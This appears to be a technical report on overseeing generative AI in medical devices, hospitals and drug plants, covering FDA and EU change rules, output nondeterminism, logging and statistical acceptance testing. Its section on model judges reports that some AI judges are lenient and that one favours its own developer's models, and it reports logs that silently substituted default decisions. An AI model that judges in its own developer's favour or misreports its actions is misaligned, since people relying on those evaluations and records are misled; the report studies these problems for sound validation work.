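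The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of the model at one moment. The argument is persuasive for software that changes every few weeks, but Innolitics sells help with this kind of testing, and the trade moves some of the risk onto the first patients. Monitoring is a good substitute only where errors are found quickly and someone can stop the device in time.

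**Changes to the model.** The paper covers changes made by the manufacturer and by the developer of the underlying model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the underlying model can influence, among other things, what the device refuses to answer and how it formats its output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's options for handling a change range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation before release. The agency also raises predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), under which a manufacturer could repeat the original tests on the changed device.

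A PCCP would not catch a model update that a cloud provider makes without notice, because its tests would run too late, if at all. The FDA therefore asks how manufacturers should detect such changes and mentions contracts and technical controls. Innolitics had suggested in 2024 that manufacturers could rerun a fixed set of tests every night, which would catch large changes within a day but could miss a rare error. Using a fixed model version would be a stronger safeguard where the developer offers one.

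The paper also suggests a voluntary master file. A model developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model, including how it was trained, where it fails on medical questions and how much notice of updates the developer promises. With the developer's permission, device manufacturers could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. This would help the regulator more than the hospital. The FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

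RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA had received more than 500 comments by early November. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), dated 19 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and to keep software that is not a device out of the framework. On 3 November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency plans to develop a policy. That could take a while, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later, according to Covington.

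### Changes under EU law

Manufacturers in the EU have to watch two rules about change, and the rules use similar words for different tests.

The Medical Device Regulation allows many older devices to stay on sale under certificates or declarations from the previous directives until 31 December 2027 for the higher-risk classes and 31 December 2028 for the rest. A device loses this concession if its manufacturer makes a *significant change* to its design or intended purpose. Under the EU's guidance, MDCG 2020-3, a fix for a software error is minor, while a new or substantially altered algorithm is significant. A vendor that adds a language model to an older decision tool may therefore have to get a full certificate under the regulation years earlier than it had planned. The hospital might want to ask which certificate covers the new version before it accepts the update.

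A different procedure applies to devices that already have a certificate under the regulation. The manufacturer has to tell its notified body about substantial changes. If the notified body assessed the device's technical file, the manufacturer also needs its approval for changes that could affect the device's safety or performance.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds a category of change called a *substantial modification*. This is a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider (the company that supplies it) did not foresee in the original assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. A change to the intended purpose also counts. The provider must then have the system reassessed. AI devices are high-risk if device law already requires a notified body to assess them, as it does for most software that informs treatment.

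The Act has an allowance similar to a PCCP for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Replacing one language model with another does not quite fit this allowance, since the old model was not learning. But the general definition of substantial modification also depends on whether the provider foresaw the change, so a provider could describe in its first assessment how it will test and adopt new model versions. A provider would struggle to argue that it had foreseen a replacement the model developer made without telling it.

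The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet bind device manufacturers. The 2024 text set 2 August 2027 as the date they would start to apply to products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date. In December 2025 it also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these requirements would not apply to them directly.

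Under the Act, a hospital or any other organisation takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a hospital edits the standing instructions of a note-drafting tool so that it also recommends how urgently each patient needs treatment, the hospital has changed the tool's purpose and can no longer rely on the vendor's documentation.

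### What falls to the hospital

For software outside device law, such as most US tools that draft notes or summarise charts, no regulator reviews the model before use. The hospital can draw on rules that apply to the vendor, safety standards and advice from accreditors, which vary widely in how binding they are.

US certification rules for health records bind vendors that want certification, and most hospitals buy certified systems because Medicare expects them to under its reporting programme. Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required certified systems to give users access to certain facts about the predictive tools the vendor supplies. These "source attributes" include a tool's intended use, the data behind it, its test results and the vendor's process for updating it. The rule defines predictive tools broadly enough to include a language model that makes a clinical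 recommendation. A vendor can argue that a tool that only tidies a note supports no decision and needs no disclosure.

In December 2025 the US health department proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would remove these disclosure requirements. A hospital that plans to use the disclosures as evidence should check whether the rule is final, and should write the same items into its contract either way. The most useful item is the update process, which helps the hospital decide when to retest.

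England puts more of the duty on the hospital. DCB0160 is an NHS standard on clinical safety for organisations that deploy health IT, and DCB0129 is its counterpart for manufacturers. Under DCB0160, the hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer's team keeps a hazard log, which records what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt a patient, and what the hospital does to prevent it. The hospital explains in a report why it considers the system safe, and reviews that reasoning when the system changes. The standard applies whether or not the software is a device. It was written for conventional software and contains no test for generated text, but a hazard log works equally well for a drafting tool because it starts from harm to the patient and does not depend on how the software works.

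In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance on responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals set up AI governance, assess risk and bias, monitor quality after deployment, report safety events and train staff. A hospital without any procedure could use it as a list of what to set up, but one that already runs change control will find little new in it. The guidance contains no performance thresholds, so two hospitals could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

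### A record system that drafts replies to patients

Suppose a US hospital's medical records vendor releases a feature that drafts replies to patients' messages, using the message and parts of the patient's chart. A nurse edits each draft and sends it. The vendor calls the feature a writing aid.

The hospital's safety team starts with three messages from the previous week. One patient wants to move an appointment. Another has felt dizzy since starting a new blood pressure tablet and asks whether to stop taking it. A third has had a tight chest since that morning.

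A reply about the appointment is administrative and stays outside device law, but the reply about the tablet contains a treatment recommendation. The vendor can argue that the nurse is the user, that she can look at the chart, and that the FDA accepts recommendations that a professional reviews and finalises. The opposing argument is that the text addresses the patient, and software that advises patients is a device. The vendor's case is stronger if the draft shows the nurse which facts it used, not just the finished reply. The FDA's decision-support guidance focuses on tools for professionals and does not settle the question, so the hospital asks the vendor for its position in writing.

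The message about the chest is the most dangerous. A draft that suggests rest and an appointment next week could delay emergency care, and the urgency leaves the nurse little time to check anything. If the vendor added a filter to spot urgent messages and pass them on without a draft, the filter might itself need clearance, because the FDA treats software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition from a patient's information and alerts a clinician. The hospital chooses a simpler process in which a nurse reads every incoming message, as before, and presses a button for a draft only when the message is not urgent.

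The team then writes down the tool's intended use, which is to draft replies to non-urgent messages for a nurse, who reads the message, the draft and the relevant part of the chart before sending. The team also opens a hazard log along the lines of DCB0160, although no American rule requires one.

| Hazard | Possible harm | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Draft reassures a patient who needs care soon | Delayed treatment | Nurse reads the message before seeing any draft |
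| Draft relies on an old medication list | Wrong advice on a medicine | Tool shows the list and its date beside the draft |
| Draft promises a test that nobody ordered | Patient waits for a result that never comes | Nurse checks the orders before sending any promise |
| Draft includes another patient's details | Breach of privacy | Hospital stops the tool and reports the incident |

Before switching the feature on, the hospital runs it on several hundred past messages, and nurses compare the drafts with the replies staff sent. The test set includes messages in poor English and messages that mention two problems at once, because these are easy to misread. The hospital then runs the tool in shadow mode for a few weeks. Having nurses check the drafts reduces the risk but cannot be the only safeguard, since studies have found that clinicians miss many of the errors in drafts.

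State disclosure requirements can also depend on whether a nurse reviews an AI-drafted message. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities to label clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients and to explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed are exempt. If nurses begin to send drafts unread, the hospital may lose that exemption without any change to the software's settings.

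Six months later the vendor announces three updates. The drafts will use a newer model, the tool will read imaging reports as well as medication lists, and it will be able to answer questions about repeat prescriptions without a nurse. The new model does not change the intended use, so the hospital repeats its tests on past messages, adds some recent messages and compares the results with the first round. Imaging reports bring new hazards, such as a draft that reveals a possible tumour before the doctor has called the patient, so the team adds them to the log and writes new test cases.

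The hospital keeps the automatic answers switched off. Without the nurse, the software would advise patients directly, and the vendor would lose its main argument that the feature is not a device. A request for more tablets can also hide a clinical problem, such as a patient running out early because she has been doubling the dose. The hospital asks the vendor whether it has FDA clearance for this use or a written reason why it needs none.

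## Why the same input can give different outputs

When the hospital reruns its past patient messages on the vendor's newer model, some drafts will differ from the first round. Some of those differences would have appeared even if the vendor had changed nothing. The hospital cannot interpret its test results until it knows how much the drafts vary when the software stays the same.

### Where the variation comes from

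**Sampling.** The software usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature, T, determines how much chance is involved. If the model gives a token a score of z, the token's probability is e^(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all possible tokens. Suppose the drug plant's classifier, at T = 1, gives "not critical" 60% and "critical" 40%. About four runs in ten will then come out "critical". The probability of "not critical" rises to 69% at T = 0.5 and 88% at T = 0.2. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding. Temperature affects how the software samples but doesn't change what the model has learned, as a University of New Mexico teaching page explains. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, also makes the draws repeat. But a seed controls only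 sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

Greedy decoding should give the same text every time but often doesn't, partly because computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1230, it gets 1234 and stores 1230, and adding another 4 again leaves 1230. If it adds the two fours first and then adds 8 to 1230, it gets 1238 and stores 1240. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions, and a model performs an enormous number of additions for each word. If the order stays the same, rounding gives the same result each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that repeating one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip gave identical results.

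**Batching.** A server processes many customers' requests together, in a batch, to keep expensive chips busy. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service, and the chip's software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition. The same deviation description can therefore get slightly different scores on a quiet Sunday and a busy Monday morning, although no other customer's text is mixed into it. These small differences grow from one calculation to the next and can eventually change a word, according to *LLM-42* (2026).

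Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the model's arithmetic with a version whose results do not depend on batch size, all thousand responses were identical.

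Rounding changes which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports tests on several chips and models in which rounding made a negligible difference to probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one to those between 0.2 and 0.8. At the plant, borderline deviations are therefore the most likely to change class. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that models that write out long reasoning before they answer are affected more, because an early rounding difference can change the reasoning that follows.

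**Expert routing.** Many large models contain sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The standard router makes the same choice whenever it receives the same internal numbers, according to *Variational Routing* (2026), but a rounding difference could send a token to another expert. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes routers that drop or redistribute tokens when an expert reaches its capacity, so other customers' requests might affect the route. Oswald, Pérignon and colleagues list routing among the main causes of variation. But routing need not cause variation, since Qwen3-235B routes tokens among experts and its output became identical once the lab had fixed the arithmetic.

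**Hardware and serving software.** The most detailed test of their effect is in Suzuki (2026), *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. Suzuki works for a Tokyo company that sells a deterministic system for checking device documents, so his findings call for some caution. He moved that system from one type of Nvidia chip to another without changing the software or settings, and 34 of 776 assessments changed their label, for example from "satisfied" to "cannot determine". Two machines with the new chip type gave identical results, so the chip type was the cause.

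Outputs can also vary because the host makes an error or changes the model. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a faulty sampling program had made its model Claude produce random anomalies at certain batch sizes (recounted in Khatchadourian and Franco, *LLM Output Drift*, 2025). *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) reports that a hosted model changed during the study, after which 185 of 300 outputs came back empty with identical code and prompts.

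**Retrieval.** Tools that look up documents before answering have another source of variation. Large indexes often use approximate search, which finds near matches quickly without comparing the query with every document, and the results can depend on the order in which documents were added. *ContextNest* (2026) ran 50 queries 20 times each over 1,060 documents, rebuilding the index in a shuffled order every five runs. The documents returned varied between runs for 40 of the 50 queries. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) showed that the search can be perfectly repeatable when the index is not rebuilt.

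The plant's own store changes every time staff close a deviation, which can greatly change the generated text. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined a search product that answers from Reddit posts. For small communities, the answer was nearly identical about 75% of the time when the product found the same posts, and almost never when it found different ones.

### How much hosted models vary

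Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, among others, examined this variation in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. Khatchadourian and Franco later tested it on financial work, in 2025. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about company filings, drafting client summaries and writing database queries. They ran each model 16 times per condition, for a total of 480 runs. At temperature 0, two small models gave identical output every time, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 12.5% of runs. Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that large models are inherently less repeatable and recommended small ones for regulated work.

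Later evidence doesn't support model size as the explanation. Qwen3-235B is about twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B and became fully repeatable after a change to the arithmetic. Suzuki sent one open model 70 prompts, five times each, in eight simultaneous streams. With batch-independent arithmetic switched on, all 350 outputs were identical. With it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label varied on five. How the host runs the model matters more than the model's size. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports a similar contrast from 4,104 experiments in 2026. At temperature 0 with fixed seeds, hosted models reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time and locally run models did so 95.6% of the time.

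Suzuki's main experiment is closest to what a vendor's customer would see. He built 70 prompts, each with one requirement to check, from public FDA documents on blood glucose meters, and sent them to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He reached each model by two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud company, for 14 combinations of model and route. He sent each prompt five times on each of two days.

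Every combination gave different outputs for at least one prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label. Within a day, the number of prompts whose label changed ranged from 0 to 18. For a requirement of at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" in one run, "not satisfied" in another and "cannot determine" in the other three.

The quoted evidence varied more than the labels did. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 prompts through Anthropic's service but cited different passages on 23. The route mattered for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which varied its text on 31 prompts through Anthropic and on two through Amazon, so a validation record that gives only the model's name may not identify what the plant tested. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but its label for one or two prompts changed between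 the first day and the second, which a one-day test would have missed.

The agreement rate also depends on the number of runs per case. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, considers a tool that gives one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. If a vendor reports "73% agreement", the plant has to ask how many times the vendor ran each case.

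### What can be fixed, and by whom

| Fix | What it removes | What it costs | Open to a customer of a hosted tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Random choice of words | Almost nothing | Only if the vendor sets it and the model accepts it |
| Batch-independent arithmetic | The effect of other users' requests | Slower answers | No, the host decides |
| Self-hosted frozen model | Unannounced changes to weights, chips or software | Chips, staff and a narrower choice of models | Only if the vendor lets customers connect their own model |
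| Caching | Variation when exactly the same request recurs | Storage, and the tool repeats its errors too | Only if the vendor builds it in |
| Frozen index with exact search | Different documents for the same query | Slower search, and new records stay out until the next update | Usually the vendor decides |

Greedy decoding, which uses a temperature of 0, is easy to use but becoming less available. Of the seven models Suzuki tested, four rejected that setting, and Google's two accepted it but ignored it. Where he could turn down the models' reasoning, the number of prompts whose labels changed rose in seven of eight cases.

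Batch-independent arithmetic lengthened Suzuki's test by 18%. Thinking Machines Lab's first attempt took 55 seconds to process 1,000 requests and a later one took 42, compared with 26 for standard software. An organisation that runs its own model can now use this arithmetic in vLLM, the serving program Suzuki used, and in SGLang, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. It doesn't work with every model, and Suzuki could not use it with one of his three open models.

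A frozen model on the organisation's own machines gives the most control, but the organisation then has to keep the weights, the software and eventually the chips. EU law requires device manufacturers to keep technical documentation for ten years, or 15 for implants, and Suzuki notes that a chip model may not stay on the market that long.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that caches each response under a fingerprint of the whole request and returns the stored text if the same request comes again. One extra comma in the description produces a new fingerprint and a new call to the model. If the plant tests the software by sending one description ten times and gets ten identical classes, the repeated answers may have come from the cache rather than from new calls to the model.

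### Four properties that people confuse

Suppose the plant tests its classifier on a deviation that reads "CR2 at 12 °C from 02:00 to 08:00". At this plant, CR2 means cold room 2, which must stay below 8 °C. The model interprets "CR2" as a clean room, where 12 °C is only a little cold, and answers "not critical". It gives the same answer and summary in all twenty runs, so the tool is repeatable but wrong. When the tester writes "cold room 2" instead, the class changes to "critical".

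Four different properties are involved here:

- the same output for the same input
- the same decision, even if the wording differs
- a correct output
- stable behaviour when the input changes slightly

The classifier had the first two and lacked the others. A tool can have the second without the first. For example, when Gemini 3.6 Flash was run through Google's own service, its text varied within a day on 52 of Suzuki's 70 prompts, but its labels never changed.

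A model can reach the same decision each time from different evidence. In *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), two models each worked through 100 invented cases three times, using tools to look up records. Half the cases were compliance alerts about transactions and half were errors in financial data. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated their decisions about 95% and 94% of the time, but repeated the lookups behind them, with the same inputs and results, only 52% and 45% of the time. An auditor who compared only the decisions would miss these differences. In one case, Sonnet decided to escalate all three times, but in one run it searched for earlier cases and found none, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 of them.

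*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five small models on 200 medical licensing questions, each worded five ways. Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings on 77 of the questions. It was the most consistent model in the study and, among those trained to follow instructions, generally the least accurate. These models are older, but newer ones do this too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) covers models including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the cases where a model was consistent but wrong, it gave the identical wrong answer to every version of the question 77.7% of the time.

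Consistency between runs is still some evidence that an answer is right. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents were right 82–87% of the time on tasks where their repeated runs took at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% of the time where the runs took four or more. This pattern did not hold on hard tasks, where most of the consistent answers were wrong. Disagreement between runs is therefore a good reason to send a case to a person, but agreement is only weak evidence that the case doesn't need review.

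Small changes in the input can also cause errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a test of 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam. Adding one irrelevant passage cut the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%, while the models stayed consistent from run to run. Operators routinely include irrelevant details in deviation descriptions.

### Whether regulators should require determinism

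The European draft Annex 22 would require identical outputs for identical inputs in critical uses. The strongest argument for such a rule is that it makes errors easier to investigate. Suppose the plant shipped a bad batch because of the CR2 error. With a deterministic tool, an investigator can reproduce the wrong class, change one detail at a time and find that the abbreviation caused it. If the tool's outputs vary, a single run that returns "critical" proves little, because the tool may have changed or may have sampled a different word. The investigator would need many runs for each detail.

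Determinism would also make regression testing work again, because the plant could attribute every changed result to the update. This is how Suzuki identified the 34 assessments that the new chip had altered. He adds that a changed result may not be meaningful and that an unchanged one may still be wrong.

But determinism does not make a program accurate on new inputs. A program that marks every deviation "not critical" is deterministic, yet it misses every critical one. A strict rule requiring determinism could even lead plants to choose worse tools. Khatchadourian and Franco recommended small models for all regulated tasks because their outputs are repeatable, but acknowledged that they had not measured correctness. A plant that followed this advice without testing accuracy could end up with a model like Gemma 2.

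Determinism also removes a warning sign, because running the same input again can no longer expose a doubtful answer by producing a different one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues for keeping the variation. Suzuki replies that the owner of a deterministic system can vary its settings on purpose to find the doubtful cases. That works for someone who runs the model, but customers of a hosted tool usually can't change those settings.

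Requiring determinism would be reasonable as an aid to investigation, alongside a separate test of accuracy. But making it a condition for all critical use would exclude almost every hosted model, and good logs can provide much of the same benefit.

### What logs recover without determinism

*NovaFabric* (2026) distinguishes rerunning a model from reconstructing what it did. Reconstruction needs only stored evidence. For each use, the plant would want to store the full text the model received (including the vendor's standing instructions and any retrieved passages), the model version, the host and settings, the raw response, and a record of what the staff member then did.

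With that record, an investigator can see exactly what the reviewer saw. If the log shows that the search returned three past deviations about clean rooms, the investigator can identify the likely cause of the CR2 error without another run. To find out what the tool would have answered to "cold room 2", or how often it would repeat the error, the investigator has to run the case many times and report a rate, such as 30 wrong answers in 50 runs.

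The software that writes logs can omit or misstate what happened. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the same lookups from the records of 48 runs. The records still agreed with each other perfectly and passed a format check, and only a comparison with a separate record of completed lookups revealed every gap. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, he reports faults in his earlier logs. They showed a temperature of 0 for requests to Anthropic that had omitted the setting. When the software couldn't read a model's answer, it filled in a default decision, and the log did not mark the substitution. At the plant, this would mean logging a "not critical" that no model produced.

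A plant that uses a hosted tool may see only the finished summary and class, because the vendor holds the rest of the record. The plant should ask for an export of the full record before it relies on the tool, and find out how long the vendor keeps it. Developers retire hosted models on a few months' notice, and once a version is retired, an investigator can no longer rerun the case and has only the log.

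## Designing acceptance tests for variable outputs

The classifier's answers can vary, so the plant can't sign it off after one correct run, as it did with the due date. Suppose a tester runs 100 old deviations through it and finds two errors. Whether that is good enough depends on which errors they were, where the 100 cases came from, and what the plant had decided to accept before the test.

### From a script to a claim

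The plant starts with a written claim, such as "We are 95% confident that the tool classifies fewer than 10% of the critical deviations at our three sites as 'not critical'."

The claim covers only the error that could release a bad batch. The plant sets a separate, looser limit for the opposite error. For the bank's narrative writer, the serious error would be leaving out the reason for suspicion, and for the hospital's reply drafts, it would be reassuring a patient who needs care.

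The claim also specifies a population, meaning all the inputs it is supposed to cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 announcement of a report on the subject, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The plant cares about the larger population because it wants to know how the tool will handle next month's deviations, so it has to draw its test cases at random from real records. Examples that the vendor picked, or that a tester happened to remember, show only how the tool does on those examples.

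The acceptance threshold should reflect the harm an error can do and how often the old process makes the same error. If the threshold is a 10% miss rate for critical deviations, testing at 95% confidence means a tool missing 10% or more has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

The plant has to settle all of this before testing. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 would also require an approved test plan that explains how to calculate each result. IntuitionLabs' *Changing AI Models in Validated Workflows* (2026) warns against choosing criteria to fit the new model's results. If a plant sets a 15% limit only after seeing a 12% miss rate, passing that limit is not evidence that the model is acceptable.

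### How many cases

The simplest test allows no errors. If the tool gets a share p of cases wrong, it gets one random case right with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The plant wants a tool with an error rate of p to have only a 5% chance of doing that, so it sets (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the plant needs 299 cases. Dividing three by the error rate gives a quick approximation.

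To allow one error, the plant adds the probability of exactly one error, n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), to the probability of no errors and finds the smallest n that brings the total to 5% or less. The table gives the results.

| To show, with 95% confidence, an error rate under | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 cases | 93 cases | 124 cases |
| 1% | 299 cases | 473 cases | 628 cases |
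| 0.1% | 2,995 cases | 4,742 cases | 6,294 cases |

A test that allows no errors needs the fewest cases, but it rejects many good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, passes a 299-case test of this kind only 22% of the time. With 628 cases and two errors allowed, it passes 39% of the time. A plant that expects a good tool to make occasional mistakes should run the larger test.

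The plant also has to choose a row and column in advance. Suppose it plans for 299 cases, sees one error, and adds 174 more cases to reach 473. A tool with an error rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Some statistical designs allow for a second look, but the plant must write one into the plan.

### Repeated runs

Running the tool again takes much less work than finding and labelling new cases, but results for the same case tend to agree. Running 30 deviations ten times each therefore gives less information than testing 300 different deviations. The plant's classifier misread "CR2" in all twenty runs, so each run gave the tester the same information.

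Statisticians measure this with the within-case correlation, ρ. It is 1 if every run of a case gives the same result and 0 if the runs of a case are no more alike than runs of different cases. With m runs per case, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten runs per case and a correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same case, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so 300 runs are equivalent to about 300 / 8.2 ≈ 37 independent runs. If all 300 runs are correct, a tester who treats them as independent will claim an error rate under 1%, but the evidence only supports a claim of under about 8%.

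Separate cases can also be too alike to count as independent. A cold room with a faulty door may cause five deviations in a month, all described in the same operator's words. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a methods paper from Anthropic, Miller (2024) measured the effect of such grouping in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for it tripled the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average. The plant can avoid most of the problem by taking one deviation per incident.

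Repeated runs of a test case reduce the variance of the estimate less when their results are more strongly correlated. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. A second run then cuts the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. At a correlation of 0.8, ten runs of each case cut the variance by only 18%, while running ten times as many cases once each would cut it by 90%.

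The correlation between repeated answers to the same question varies by task. NIST compared two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models tended to get a given question either always right or always wrong. On questions about logical validity, their results varied more from one attempt to the next. A tester would therefore learn more from repeating questions in the second set.

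Repeats are still worth running when the plant has used up its critical deviations, or when it wants to find cases where the tool gives inconsistent results. They can also expose an occasional failure on one important input. If the tool misclassifies a deviation in one run out of ten, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, by the sample-size formula. The plant should report these runs separately from the main count.

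Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make the results more consistent, because that changes the behaviour being tested. The plant should run the tests with the live tool's settings.

### Comparison with the old process

The "No decrease" clause of draft Annex 22 requires the plant to measure its old process first. The panel found that staff had caught 36 of 40 critical deviations, but this gives only a rough estimate of their performance because it is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 76% to 97%.

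If the plant demands 95% confidence that the tool is not even slightly worse than the staff, a tool exactly as good as the staff will fail 19 times in 20, because chance will rarely put it far enough ahead to pass. The usual solution is a non-inferiority test, a method from drug trials. The plant decides how much worse the tool could acceptably be, say five percentage points, and tests whether it is worse by more than that. The margin is a judgement about acceptable risk to patients, so it needs a written reason.

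The archive makes this comparison cheaper than it sounds. It already holds the class that staff chose for each old deviation, so the plant can run the tool on the same cases and have experts who see neither answer decide which is correct. The number of critical deviations it needs is then roughly

n = 6.18 × d / margin²

Here d is the share of cases that one of the two gets right and the other gets wrong. The 6.18 comes from requiring 95% confidence and giving an equally good tool an 80% chance of passing. With d at 10% and a margin of five points, the plant needs about 250 critical deviations. With a margin of ten points it would need only about 60, which will tempt some plants to choose the wider margin.

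### Comparison of two versions

When the vendor replaces the model, the plant can run the old test cases through the new version and compare the two versions' answers case by case. If the new version corrects 14 errors among 400 cases but gets 6 wrong that the old version got right, the pass rate rises by two percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes/no results, uses only the 20 cases on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally accurate, each of those cases would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time, so the plant cannot conclude that the new version is better.

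The plant also cannot conclude that the versions are equal without a margin. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, ran both tests on 100 medical exam questions, before and after shuffling the order of the answer options. For three of four models, the effect on accuracy was within five points in either direction. Afrasyab added the margin after seeing the data, which a plant should not do.

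Some of the 20 changes may be ordinary variation between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by comparing two samples from the same model to see how large a difference appears when the model has not changed. The plant can do the same if it runs the old version twice before the vendor withdraws it.

Someone should then read each new error. If an update introduces six, and five are harmless but the sixth classes a sterility failure as "not critical", the plant may refuse the update regardless of the statistics. The plant can't see this from a total, so it has to keep the result for every case.

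### Scoring free text

A summary can be wrong in many ways, unlike a class, which is either right or wrong, so the plant needs a rubric, a list of written criteria that a grader applies to each output. For the deviation summary, four criteria may be enough: it states what failed, how long the failure lasted, and which batches were exposed, and it does not contradict the operator's description. A summary that misses any of these fails. Style does not affect the result.

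Two experts should grade the same sample separately before anyone relies on the rubric. Their raw agreement can overstate how consistently they apply it. If each passes 90% of summaries, they would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If these experts agree on 91% of summaries, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

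Low agreement between reviewers usually means that the question is vague. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two trained experts reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user and 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view. A plant whose experts disagree about "adequate detail" should replace the phrase with a criterion they can check.

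### A second model as the judge

Experts are slow and expensive, so many testers have a second language model, called a judge, apply the rubric. The evidence on judges is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 that reported a simple agreement rate, judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Agreement was higher on narrow factual checks (89% for statements in hospital summaries, for example) than on counselling (73%). One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

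An average can also hide poor agreement on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 for three judges against a human consensus on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The plant needs to know if its judge is excellent on "what failed" but poor on "for how long".

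Model judges also tend to be lenient, and can favour their own developer's models. Afrasyab deleted details from medical conversations and tested whether models' answers indicated that something was missing. On a sample of 50 answers, four model judges approved 66% to 84%. One clinician approved 52% and another 70%, so part of the gap between judges and clinicians was disagreement among the clinicians. As a judge, GPT-5.5 was about ten percentage points more likely to approve answers from its own developer's model, after accounting for its general leniency. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), model judges mostly agreed with specialists on the best tool but ranked the others quite differently.

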